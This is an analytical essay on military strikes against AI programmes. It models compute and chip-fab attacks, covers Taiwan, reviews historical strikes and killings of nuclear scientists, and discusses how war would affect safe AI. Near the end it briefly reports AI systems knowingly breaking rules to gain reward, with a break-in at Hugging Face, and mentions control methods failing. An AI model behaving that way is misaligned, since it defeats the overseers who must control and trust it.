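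The strikes are weak evidence of how long an attack could delay an AI programme. Cloud customers who keep copies of their data at another site can move there, so their services may return well before the damaged building is repaired. But a developer that lost its main training cluster would need a great many new chips, or would have to divert chips from other work. Iran also hit only three of Amazon's many sites. It showed that a state with modest means will attack commercial data centres and can interrupt their services, but stopping a superpower's AI programme would require a far larger attack.

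### A model of strikes on compute

The 2026 model estimates how long such an attack would delay the United States or China in reaching a given level of AI, such as AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or superintelligence. It calculates the delay by comparing when the country would reach that level with and without the attack.

Each level corresponds to an amount of effective compute, which takes account of algorithms as well as chips. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles with the same chips. The growth of the world's computing capacity comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean. Each country's share, and how its chips are divided among sites, are based on Epoch AI's data, except that China's share comes from other estimates, which put it at about 14% of the world's compute. The model lowers this to 9% by the time of the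 attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off China's imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips. The rate at which algorithms improve comes from a model of software progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That rate depends partly on compute, which researchers use to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that design experiments.

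The attacks vary in how much compute they destroy, whether they also hit chip production, and whether they continue. A much simpler example with invented numbers helps explain the results. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total triples every year.

| Attack | Compute just after the attack | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Destroys 90% of existing compute | 10 | 210 | 810 |
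| Cuts the supply of new compute by 90% | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Does both | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Does both, then destroys 90% of whatever is added | 10 | 12 | 18 |

A strike on data centres alone would cause only a short delay. The country would lose 90 units of compute but still add 800 over the next two years, so by then the loss would be only a tenth of what it would otherwise have had. If it needed 300 units to build a dangerous system, it would get them about two months late. In the full model too, destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's present compute has very little effect on when it reaches the later levels of AI.

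Attacking chip production alone can delay the defender's AI development nearly ten times as long as destroying data centres. The loss of the leading fabs and packaging plants would probably remove over 90% of new compute for years, even if the companies that supply their machines and memory were unharmed. The delay is longest when AI is still immature and most of the compute the defender will need does not yet exist. An attack causes little delay by about the time powerful models begin to provide solid evidence of danger, because the defender has by then installed most of the chips it needs.

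In the model, a medium strike hits both data centres and chip production. The longest delay it can cause is not much longer than the delay from hitting production alone, but it shrinks more slowly as superintelligence approaches. A defender that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones, so losing the fabs still delays it at a late stage.

The most severe attack destroys 90% of existing compute, hits production, and keeps destroying 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. This is much more effective than less severe attacks, because a laboratory with plenty of chips can lose some without slowing down much, whereas one with few chips may have to abandon most of its experiments. But it would amount to a continuing war, which would be much harder to end by negotiation than a single strike.

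### What the defender could do with the chips it had left

Many companies normally share a country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. After an attack, the government would reallocate the surviving compute, and could take most of it for the leading AI project to use only for research. The model assumes that this project would receive 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any added later.

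In the example above, suppose that the leading company normally has 25 of the country's 100 units of compute and uses 60% of them, or 15 units, for research. An attack that destroyed 90% of all compute would leave it with 1.5 units for research if nothing else changed. If the government gave it nine of the ten surviving units for research, its research compute would fall by only 40%, even though the country's total had fallen by 90%.

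In the full model, the government can nearly offset the effect of a medium strike on its leading project by giving that project most of the remaining compute. After a weaker attack, the project can end up further ahead than it would have been without the attack. For example, if an attack stopped new chips from arriving but left the existing 100 units of compute intact, the government might give 90 of them to a project that had been using 15. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI could frighten Washington into giving one laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

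How much a country could gain by concentrating its chips after an attack depends on how scattered its compute was beforehand. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that China will centralise its compute in very large clusters, perhaps of more than 100,000 chips, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to its American rivals. A country that had already done this would have less to gain, and its attacker would have had fewer, more valuable sites to hit. The United States has more compute spread over more companies, so it would have more to reallocate but would also have to override more owners.

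### Why the estimates range from one year to five

The model's headline range for the delay that attacks on compute might cause is one to five years. This is a rough summary that includes earlier attacks on chip production. An attack made in the last year before superintelligence does not cause a delay of more than three years in any of the model's scenarios, so a government that waits until then should not count on five. If it struck only data centres, it might gain less than a year.

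These results depend most on the assumption that the defender will spend whatever is needed to keep building on its original schedule. But private investors and insurers would be wary of paying for billion-dollar buildings that an enemy had just shown it would destroy. Governments might step in, taking the attack as a sign that the buildings were worth replacing, but they would be doing so during a war or a grave crisis. The American Security Project's figure for stalled capacity suggests that many projects are behind schedule even in peacetime. If construction stopped, the delay would be longer than the model predicts.

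The estimates are also uncertain because they rely on an intelligence explosion in which better software reduces the number of chips the defender needs each year. An attack cannot undo discoveries that researchers have already made, and they can make more with the surviving hardware. If algorithms improve more slowly than assumed, or if progress requires very large experiments, destroying chips would delay the defender for longer.

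The model also assumes that the attack succeeds. It calculates the delay from the share of compute destroyed, regardless of how many sites that involves. An attacker would probably have to hit several dozen sites to gain a few years. This would be especially hard for China, which would have to attack more sites than the United States would and whose armed forces are less able to operate far from home. A government that feared such a large attack would escalate might hit only a handful of sites, but an attack that small would be the least likely to achieve a useful delay.

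The model includes only the loss of compute, not the deaths of engineers or the wider economic damage of a war. It is therefore best read as an estimate of how losing compute alone would affect a determined defender.

### When a delay is worth the cost

An attack that can only delay a rival is very different from one that can stop it. Suppose the attacker would lose 1 unit of value by striking, including expected losses from retaliation, and would gain 4 units by keeping the rival from superintelligence for the next ten years. If the strike would either stop the rival for all ten years or achieve nothing, it is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 25%, since a quarter of 4 is 1.

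Suppose instead that the strike is certain to work but delays the rival by only two years. If every year is worth the same, the attacker gains two-tenths of 4, or 0.8, which is less than it loses by striking. The government should therefore not strike, even though a one-in-four chance of stopping its rival altogether would be enough to justify striking.

| Delay if the strike succeeds | Value of that delay | Chance of success needed to justify a cost of 1 |
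|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4 | Not worthwhile even if certain |
| 2 years | 0.8 | Not worthwhile even if certain |
| 3 years | 1.2 | 83% |
| 5 years | 2 | 50% |
| 10 years | 4 | 25% |

The attacker could strike again each time the rival recovered. But since each strike would delay the rival by two years, the attacker would need five to cover the decade, with total losses of 5 for a benefit of 4. It would also have to expect better defences and angrier retaliation after each strike.

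Some years may be worth much more than others, so a two-year delay that put the attacker ahead could be worth far more than 0.8. A delay might also give the two governments time to negotiate, or give researchers time to make AI safer, if they could use it well during a conflict. But the harm from striking a nuclear power could easily be above 1. If it were 2, even a guaranteed five-year delay would only offset it.

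### How exposure changes the incentives

An exposed data centre is a tempting target because attacking it takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed, and its location can make it more tempting. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings warns that these would put some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region and might draw the United States into new commitments to defend them. A rival might also think it less dangerous to hit an American data centre in the Gulf than one in Virginia. If Washington considered the loss just as serious, the rival could start a much larger war than it intended.

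When both sides' data centres are exposed, each risks losing its own if it attacks first. Suppose an attacker gains 2 units from crippling its rival's data centres and loses 3 if its own are crippled. If retaliation in kind is certain, attacking leaves it 1 unit worse off. If the attack halves the chance of retaliation, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and the attacker comes out 0.5 ahead. Shared exposure therefore deters attacks only while each side can still retaliate after losing its data centres.

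If a country's AI clusters were destroyed today, it could probably still strike the attacker's clusters, because it would still have its missiles. That may change as armed forces come to rely on AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that targeting the clusters that train and serve military AI becomes plausible as rivals build AI agents into their forces. If a country's air defences or command staff depended on a few such sites, an enemy that struck them first might face a weaker response. A government that wanted both sides' vulnerability to deter attacks would therefore need to keep its means of retaliation independent of its commercial data centres.

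The leaders of a nuclear state with no AI industry might threaten both American and Chinese AI projects, hoping to be included in negotiations before either country became too strong to need them. Such a threat would be hard to believe, but the state would not be risking an AI programme of its own.

A worse problem is that attacks on chip production cause the longest delays when the evidence of danger is weakest. Using the earlier figures, suppose that an early strike would delay the rival by five years, but that the attacker sees only a 20% chance that the rival's programme will ever become dangerous. The delay would be worth 2 if the danger were real, so its expected value is 0.4. A late strike might delay the rival by two years, which would be worth 0.8 if the danger were real. If the attacker is 90% sure of the danger by then, the expected value is 0.72. Both values are below the 1 needed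 to make a strike worthwhile. The early strike would be worthwhile only if the attacker were at least 50% sure, when it would probably have little besides forecasts to go on. A cautious government would therefore tend to wait until a strike could achieve much less.

Since new compute matters more than existing compute, a state might gain more by slowing its rival's construction than by bombing what the rival has already built. Opposition to data centres is growing in the United States, and some counties have suspended new construction. *AI Sovereignty* suggests that foreign information operations could amplify this discontent and turn it against the power and water projects that data centres need. Such operations would be far less likely than bombing to start a war. They would also be hard to distinguish from genuine local opposition, so a government that suspected foreign interference might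 dismiss its own citizens' complaints as enemy propaganda.

### Taiwan

These incentives are most dangerous in Taiwan, because it is the best place to interrupt the supply of advanced chips and China claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. Stratechery argues that American policy could make an attack on Taiwan's fabs more attractive to China. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. Controls that cut China off from TSMC's chips reduce what it would lose by doing so. Stratechery therefore favours selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs so that China remains dependent on TSMC.

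Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the opposite view. He told Bloomberg at Davos in early 2026 that selling advanced chips to China would be a big mistake, and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He thinks the chips would strengthen the programme that the United States most needs to stay ahead of. A defender of sales could answer that, with more compute, China would be less afraid of falling behind and so less inclined to attack anyone. That answer will not appeal to people who think American leadership keeps the world safe.

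China still has a stake in TSMC's fabs despite export controls. In the model of strikes on compute, losing TSMC would significantly slow Chinese AI as well, partly because there would be fewer chips to smuggle. In a war over Taiwan, China could also lose much of its foreign trade and come into conflict with the United States, and the loss of chips would be only a small part of the damage. Tighter controls do make the fabs less valuable to China, as Stratechery says, but the change may be small compared with those other losses.

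Dependence on chips may also fail to deter China in the case that Stratechery worries about most, in which China believes that the United States is about to gain an unassailable advantage. China would then be weighing the loss of its chip supply against the loss of its independence, and even a large loss of chips might not stop it from attacking. Dependence would do more to restrain a Chinese government that saw AI only as an important industry, but that government would have much less reason to attack.

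In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed using the fabs' vulnerability to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Their article "Broken Nest", in the US Army War College's journal, suggested that Taiwan and the United States plan to make the island a burden for China to hold, above all by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. China would then know that it could not capture the world's most advanced chip industry, and that its own economy would suffer from the loss.

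Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of threatening to destroy the fabs to deter an invasion. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that nobody would need to destroy them, because TSMC could not go on making advanced chips without foreign equipment and components. If he was right, China would lose the supply of these chips by invading, even if the fabs survived, and the threat would do little except harm Taiwan. The Taiwanese would have to plan the destruction of their own most important industry, and might come to doubt what their allies were trying to protect. Chinese leaders who want Taiwan for national and political reasons might also be willing to take it without working fabs.

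The AI race makes the threat to destroy the fabs even less reliable. The threat deters China only if China would lose more from the fabs' destruction than it would gain from the harm to its rivals. That was easier to assume before advanced AI became a matter of national power. A Chinese government whose main aim was to slow American AI might see the destruction of TSMC as a benefit of invading Taiwan. Export controls also leave China with less to lose, so combining strict controls with a threat to destroy the fabs could weaken the threat.

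A crisis over Taiwan might also disrupt American data centres without a missile strike. According to American Security Project, the US government's cybersecurity agency reported with high confidence in February 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over the island. Data centres need the same power and water. During such a conflict, American officials might be unable to tell whether a failure at an AI cluster was a side effect of an attack on the grid or the start of a campaign against their AI programme.

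Building fabs elsewhere would reduce the incentive to destroy Taiwan's, since the rest of the world could carry on without them. Stratechery doubts that companies will pay much to insure against a war that may never happen. It thinks they are more likely to support Samsung and Intel because TSMC cannot make enough chips for them, which would also spread production out. But that would take years, and Beijing may become less certain that the United States would fight for Taiwan if the Americans needed its chips less.

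## What past attacks on weapons programmes and their scientists achieved

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from pulling ahead, so estimates of what an attack would achieve come from models. The closest real evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which, like AI programmes, were expected to cause a large shift in power and depended on expensive sites and scarce experts. Rivals have bombed and sabotaged nuclear programmes and killed their scientists, and have also planned attacks that they later abandoned.

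### How often states have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Its statistical tests found that an attack was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. According to FORRT's record of attempts to check the study, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the judgements about which cases to count.

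Peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities were very rare. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted two since 1941, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel carried out both, and had already fought wars against both countries. Most other attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had begun for different reasons. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. Israel and the United States did attack Iran in June 2025, but Iran and Israel had exchanged missile strikes the year before, so the case arguably fits the pattern of attacks following earlier fighting.

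More surprisingly, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of condemnation seemed to hold governments back. Individual decisions look less clear-cut. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and that officials in New Delhi had feared the world would condemn India. George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Such concerns can decide a close case without showing up as a general pattern in so small a set of attacks. The statistical study also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

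### Why the United States did not strike the Soviet Union

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some prominent Americans wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

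The United States was poorly equipped for a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. It had about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947 and around 50 a year later. In May 1949 a review for the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that even the full atomic offensive then planned would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would not seriously hamper a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The CIA also misjudged when the Soviet Union would first test a bomb. It thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, but the test took place in August 1949.

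American officials kept discussing preventive war after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. NSC-68, the 1950 review that set American strategy for the early Cold War, rejected it because an attack probably would not force a surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. That year President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

This is the best historical case of a state with a monopoly on a decisive technology, the position in which RAND thinks an attack over AI would be most likely. The state did not attack, partly because its monopoly gave it less military power than one might expect. A state whose AI could reliably disarm a rival would still face the moral objection to attacking, but not this practical one.

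### Why it did not strike China

Fifteen years later, the United States had far more weapons and China's programme was small. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration ordered a large intelligence effort against the programme, drew up contingency plans and asked the Soviet Union to cooperate. One of Kennedy's officials remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" might destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

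In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the first analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in East Asia, because China would remain cautious. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on open and covert attacks. He thought destroying the programme would have one large benefit, giving India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. But the United States might not know where all the facilities were. An attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would see the attack as unprovoked. Johnson thought force might be acceptable if China first committed major aggression.

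Johnson was right that the intelligence was poor, and it misled him too. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. Johnson believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and might never be completed, but it had already produced highly enriched uranium in January 1964. In August, satellite photographs showed a test site nearly ready for use, but the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year because it could not identify a source of enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. An attack limited to the supposed plutonium reactor would have left intact the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

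President Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination, wanted to avoid a war with China and had an election to win. The Soviet Union had also rebuffed American approaches in 1963 and 1964. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, and China behaved cautiously with its new weapons. But restraint had drawbacks that its critics had predicted. One official complained that the 1964 study gave too little weight to the effect on other countries, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

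A government could easily repeat the mistake over plutonium with AI. If it expected superintelligence to come from the largest data centres, it might watch those closely and miss a rival that was developing it with better algorithms.

### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes, and no Israelis were lost. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Several senior American officials credited the raid with preventing them from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

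Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq very little, because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb. Even the most sophisticated bomb design would have needed about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of how much the reactor could have produced varied by a factor of eight.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to accumulate 5 kg |
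|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical and thought that producing enough plutonium for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. These estimates assume that Iraq could have hidden the work. French technicians were at the site continuously, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited regularly, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

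After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while the weapons work continued in places they did not inspect. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* uses the raid to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves a state less secure in the long run.

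There is also a respectable case that the raid on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq down. Jeremy Tamsett argued in 2004 that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a harder route that had still not produced a bomb by 1991. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer agrees in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the new route was slower. But she also finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon as early as 1979. If Reiter is right, the raid enlarged an existing weapons programme rather than starting one.

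The two effects can coexist. Iraq took a slower route with more than 17 times as many scientists, and nobody can know how fast it would have moved along the other route. A lost war, followed by years of inspections and sanctions, finally ended the programme.

### Syria, 2007

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in September 2007 has a better claim to success. The reactor, which North Korea was helping to build, was not yet running. Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins and has not rebuilt the reactor. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Israel did not publicly admit to it until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Defenders of the attack often point out that Islamic State fighters later occupied the surrounding region.

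*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why the results of attacks differ. A state that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start again, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has more invested in continuing, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. For a state in between, an attack could either weaken or strengthen its effort. Syria fits this account well, since it had one main site and depended on a foreign supplier. Iraq fits less well, because in 1981 its programme was also at an early stage and depended on foreigners, yet the attack made it try harder.

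Past attacks delayed weapons programmes most when they were still far from producing a bomb, which is also when attacks were hardest to justify under international law. In the model of strikes on compute, the longest delays likewise came from attacks made when the evidence of danger was weakest.

### Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until it was discovered in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it disabled about 1,000 of them. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought the worm had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this because Iran's output had recovered quickly. By 2013 Iran had roughly 19,000 centrifuges, about twice as many as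 before the worm was discovered.

The 2015 agreement then limited the programme for several years. Under it, Iran removed most of those machines in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually resumed the work.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists, and the United States joined in by bombing the main enrichment facilities. Estimates of the damage varied widely depending on what people were measuring.

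| Who | When | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Night of the American strikes | The sites were "completely and totally obliterated" |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | Days later | A delay of some months |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | The day after the leak | Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | End of June | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
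| US Defense Department spokesman | Early July | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |
| US National Security Strategy | December 2025 | The strikes had "significantly degraded" the programme |

Several of these can be true together, because a country can take years to rebuild a large plant and only months to start up a small one elsewhere. Much also depends on any material it saved. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The attacks reduced Iran's capacity, but they also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

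In February 2026, eight months after the first attack, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Defense Department had estimated that the first attack would delay Iran's nuclear programme by about two years. The second war does not prove that Iran had recovered sooner, since governments also fight over missiles, allies and regimes. But the United States and Israel evidently did not think the first attack had settled the matter, and a delay is worth less if the attacker feels obliged to attack again before it ends.

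The Soufan Center (2025) warned that the American strikes could give nuclear-armed states a precedent to justify preventive attacks, and lead American partners to doubt Washington's guarantees and consider their own deterrents. A government worried about a rival's AI could now cite a recent case of the leading power using force against a danger that had not yet materialised.

### Killing scientists

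The reasoning behind assassinating scientists is that a state can rebuild a laboratory more easily than it can replace the person who knows how to run it. Four campaigns show what happened in practice.

In August 1943 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. The planners included the scientists' housing among their targets. The raid killed Walter Thiel, who led the work on the engine, but most of the leading engineers survived, including Wernher von Braun. Many of the several hundred dead were foreign forced labourers in a nearby camp. Estimates of how long the raid delayed the V-2 range from a few weeks to about two months. Germany moved production underground, where prisoners worked in deadly conditions, and fired its first V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944.

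Egypt's rocket programme of the early 1960s relied on a small group of West German specialists. Israeli agents sent them letter bombs and threatened their families. One man who supplied the programme disappeared in Munich, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptian workers. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two people working for Israel who had threatened a scientist's daughter, and the scandal contributed to the resignation of the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The Germans eventually left, but by then West Germany was offering them good jobs at home, and the rockets had never had a working guidance system, so it is hard to say how much difference the violence made. Job offers may work better than threats on foreign specialists who have no stake in the cause.

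Israel is also widely believed to have killed people who worked on Iraq's nuclear programme. Reiter says its agents may have killed an Egyptian engineer in Paris and two Iraqi engineers, all before the raid on Osirak. The Iraqi programme later grew, which suggests that a government prepared to spend heavily had no serious trouble recruiting.

The longest campaign has been against Iran. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four scientists and engineers with links to the nuclear programme. They also wounded a fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation within months. Iran kept installing centrifuges throughout. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names, which gave them another argument for keeping inspectors out. In February 2012, Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia were targeted with bombs. Israel blamed Iran for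 the attacks, which looked like retaliation in kind.

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the father of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Days later the Iranian parliament passed a law that required higher uranium enrichment and restricted inspections. The killing gave the law's supporters a powerful argument, though many of them had wanted such a law before he was killed.

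The killings in the June 2025 war were on a different scale. Israel said it had killed at least 14 scientists, including Abbasi. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, claimed the loss of the whole group had set the programme back by years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, answered that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. Losing many experts at once probably does more damage than losing one every few months, because the survivors have less time to pass on what the dead knew. But outsiders cannot yet measure the effect of the killings, which is almost impossible to separate from that of the bombing.

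### What is lost when an expert dies

Both Zarka and Lammy could find support in the idea of tacit knowledge, know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a bomb depends heavily on it. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet they took about as long to produce their own as the Americans had. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they relied a great deal on judgement gained over years of working with experienced colleagues. The two concluded that if designers everywhere stopped work and trained no successors, states might one day have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons.

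That argument concerns a whole community dying out over a generation, whereas an attack removes some experts and leaves others who can teach, so the damage depends on how many people share each skill. Suppose a programme loses a fifth of its specialists at random. A skill that only one person has is lost with a probability of 20%. If three people have it, the probability that all three are lost is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A programme with 100 essential skills would lose about 20 of them if one person held each skill, and probably none or one if three people did. The calculation understates the risk if the three people share an office, since one attack could kill them all.

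A state can protect a weapons programme against the loss of scientists by training deputies and rotating staff, which cost far less than hardening a building. It will probably do both once it learns that its scientists are in danger, so the first killings may do more damage than later ones.

### The legal position of scientists

The laws of war forbid attacking civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that designing and producing weapons is generally too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation. Some of the experts it consulted wondered whether this could hold in extreme cases, such as that of certain nuclear scientists in the Second World War whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces does not have this protection, and Fakhrizadeh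 reportedly held a senior rank in the Revolutionary Guards.

A weapons laboratory can be a lawful target in wartime even if civilians work there, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive. This does not make it lawful to attack those civilians at home. Outside armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law apply, and a government may kill only to prevent an imminent threat to life. Assassinating a researcher in peacetime would therefore almost always be illegal.

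Most AI researchers are clearly civilians. They work for private companies, often on systems that millions of people use for ordinary purposes, and many are foreign nationals. An attack on a laboratory in California could kill Chinese, Indian and British citizens as well as Americans.

### How far AI depends on particular people

AI development relies on tacit knowledge. A large training run can fail in ways that no paper describes, and engineers who have worked on several runs are quicker to see what has gone wrong. Companies pay very large sums to hire a few of these engineers from each other, which suggests that the companies consider them hard to replace.

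The same hiring also spreads researchers' knowledge. When a researcher moves to a competitor, two companies have the skill, and any one event is much less likely to destroy it, as in the example above. Much of the remaining knowledge is public, because researchers publish papers, and DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release models that anyone can study. No nuclear programme ever published so much. Killing a leading researcher would therefore slow one project for a while but have little effect on the field.

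AI is also taking over some of the engineers' work. A model that writes code or helps to diagnose a failed run contains some of the knowledge that only engineers used to have, and a company can keep copies of the model in several places. As this continues, attacks on people should cause shorter delays, and theft of models should matter more. For a time, though, a handful of people could be more important than any individual is now, if AI does most of the engineering while they still choose the direction of research. A government that is behind might see them as a bottleneck, but it would have to know who they were and that nobody else could do their job.

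Chipmaking may depend more on experienced people than AI software does. When TSMC built its fab in Arizona, it blamed delays on a shortage of skilled workers and brought in technicians from Taiwan, even though it owned the designs and could buy the same machines. If a war over Taiwan killed or scattered its chip workers, they could take longer to replace than the buildings. The estimate that attacks on compute would cause one to five years' delay doesn't include such losses.

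AI programmes look more like Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 than Syria's in 2007. The United States and China each have several competing developers, thousands of people with relevant skills and the money to start again. The Belfer Center's reasoning implies that an attack would cause a short delay, followed by greater determination and secrecy. Iraq's experience also suggests that an attack could drive an AI project into secrecy, where it would escape whatever monitoring existed before.

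The largest difference is that nearly every target in this record lacked nuclear weapons. The main exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear programme. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and Iraq was already at war with a coalition led by the United States. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during their border conflict in 1969, five years after China's first test, but decided against it. No state has attacked, in peacetime, the nuclear programme of a country that could respond with nuclear weapons. A preventive attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme would therefore have no precedent, and the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran are much better evidence of how long it might delay the victim than of how the victim would respond.

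## Whether war would make safe AI less likely

Safe development means building AI that stays under human control, with time to test it and freedom to stop. Researchers do not yet know how to keep superintelligence under control, so any delay to AI, including one caused by war, might give them time to find out. But a war could also make developers less careful and less free to stop.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it has built is no more capable than the AI it knows how to handle. Safety research raises the level it can handle, and testing shows how close it is to that level. If it gets too close, it has to be able to stop. A government that can't stop will build its next system even if tests show that the system is dangerous. Of these three safeguards,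 war most directly threatens the ability to stop, because each government will expect its enemy to take advantage of any pause.

### How war could make developers less careful

War makes governments hurry AI development. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fierce competition shifts people and AI systems from safety research to improving capabilities or fending off the adversary. Katzke and Futerman point out that control methods are most likely to fail when capabilities rise very quickly, because methods that work on weaker systems may not work on much stronger ones.

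War also makes governments secretive. OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, both published reports on the break-in at Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A government at war would probably classify such reports, and another developer might then repeat the mistake. Secrecy also excludes legislators and the public, although reducing many of the dangers of AI requires new laws and institutions as well as better engineering. Very strict security may discourage some of the best researchers from joining the project.

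If the armed forces took over an AI project, they would decide when a system was ready, and commanders losing a war might care most about whether it could help them win. The armed forces would also want AI that was good at defeating a powerful adversary, which could mean training it to seek power. But military control has some advantages. Barnett and Scher think a US national project could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading, though they still think such a project would carry a high risk of losing control of AI.

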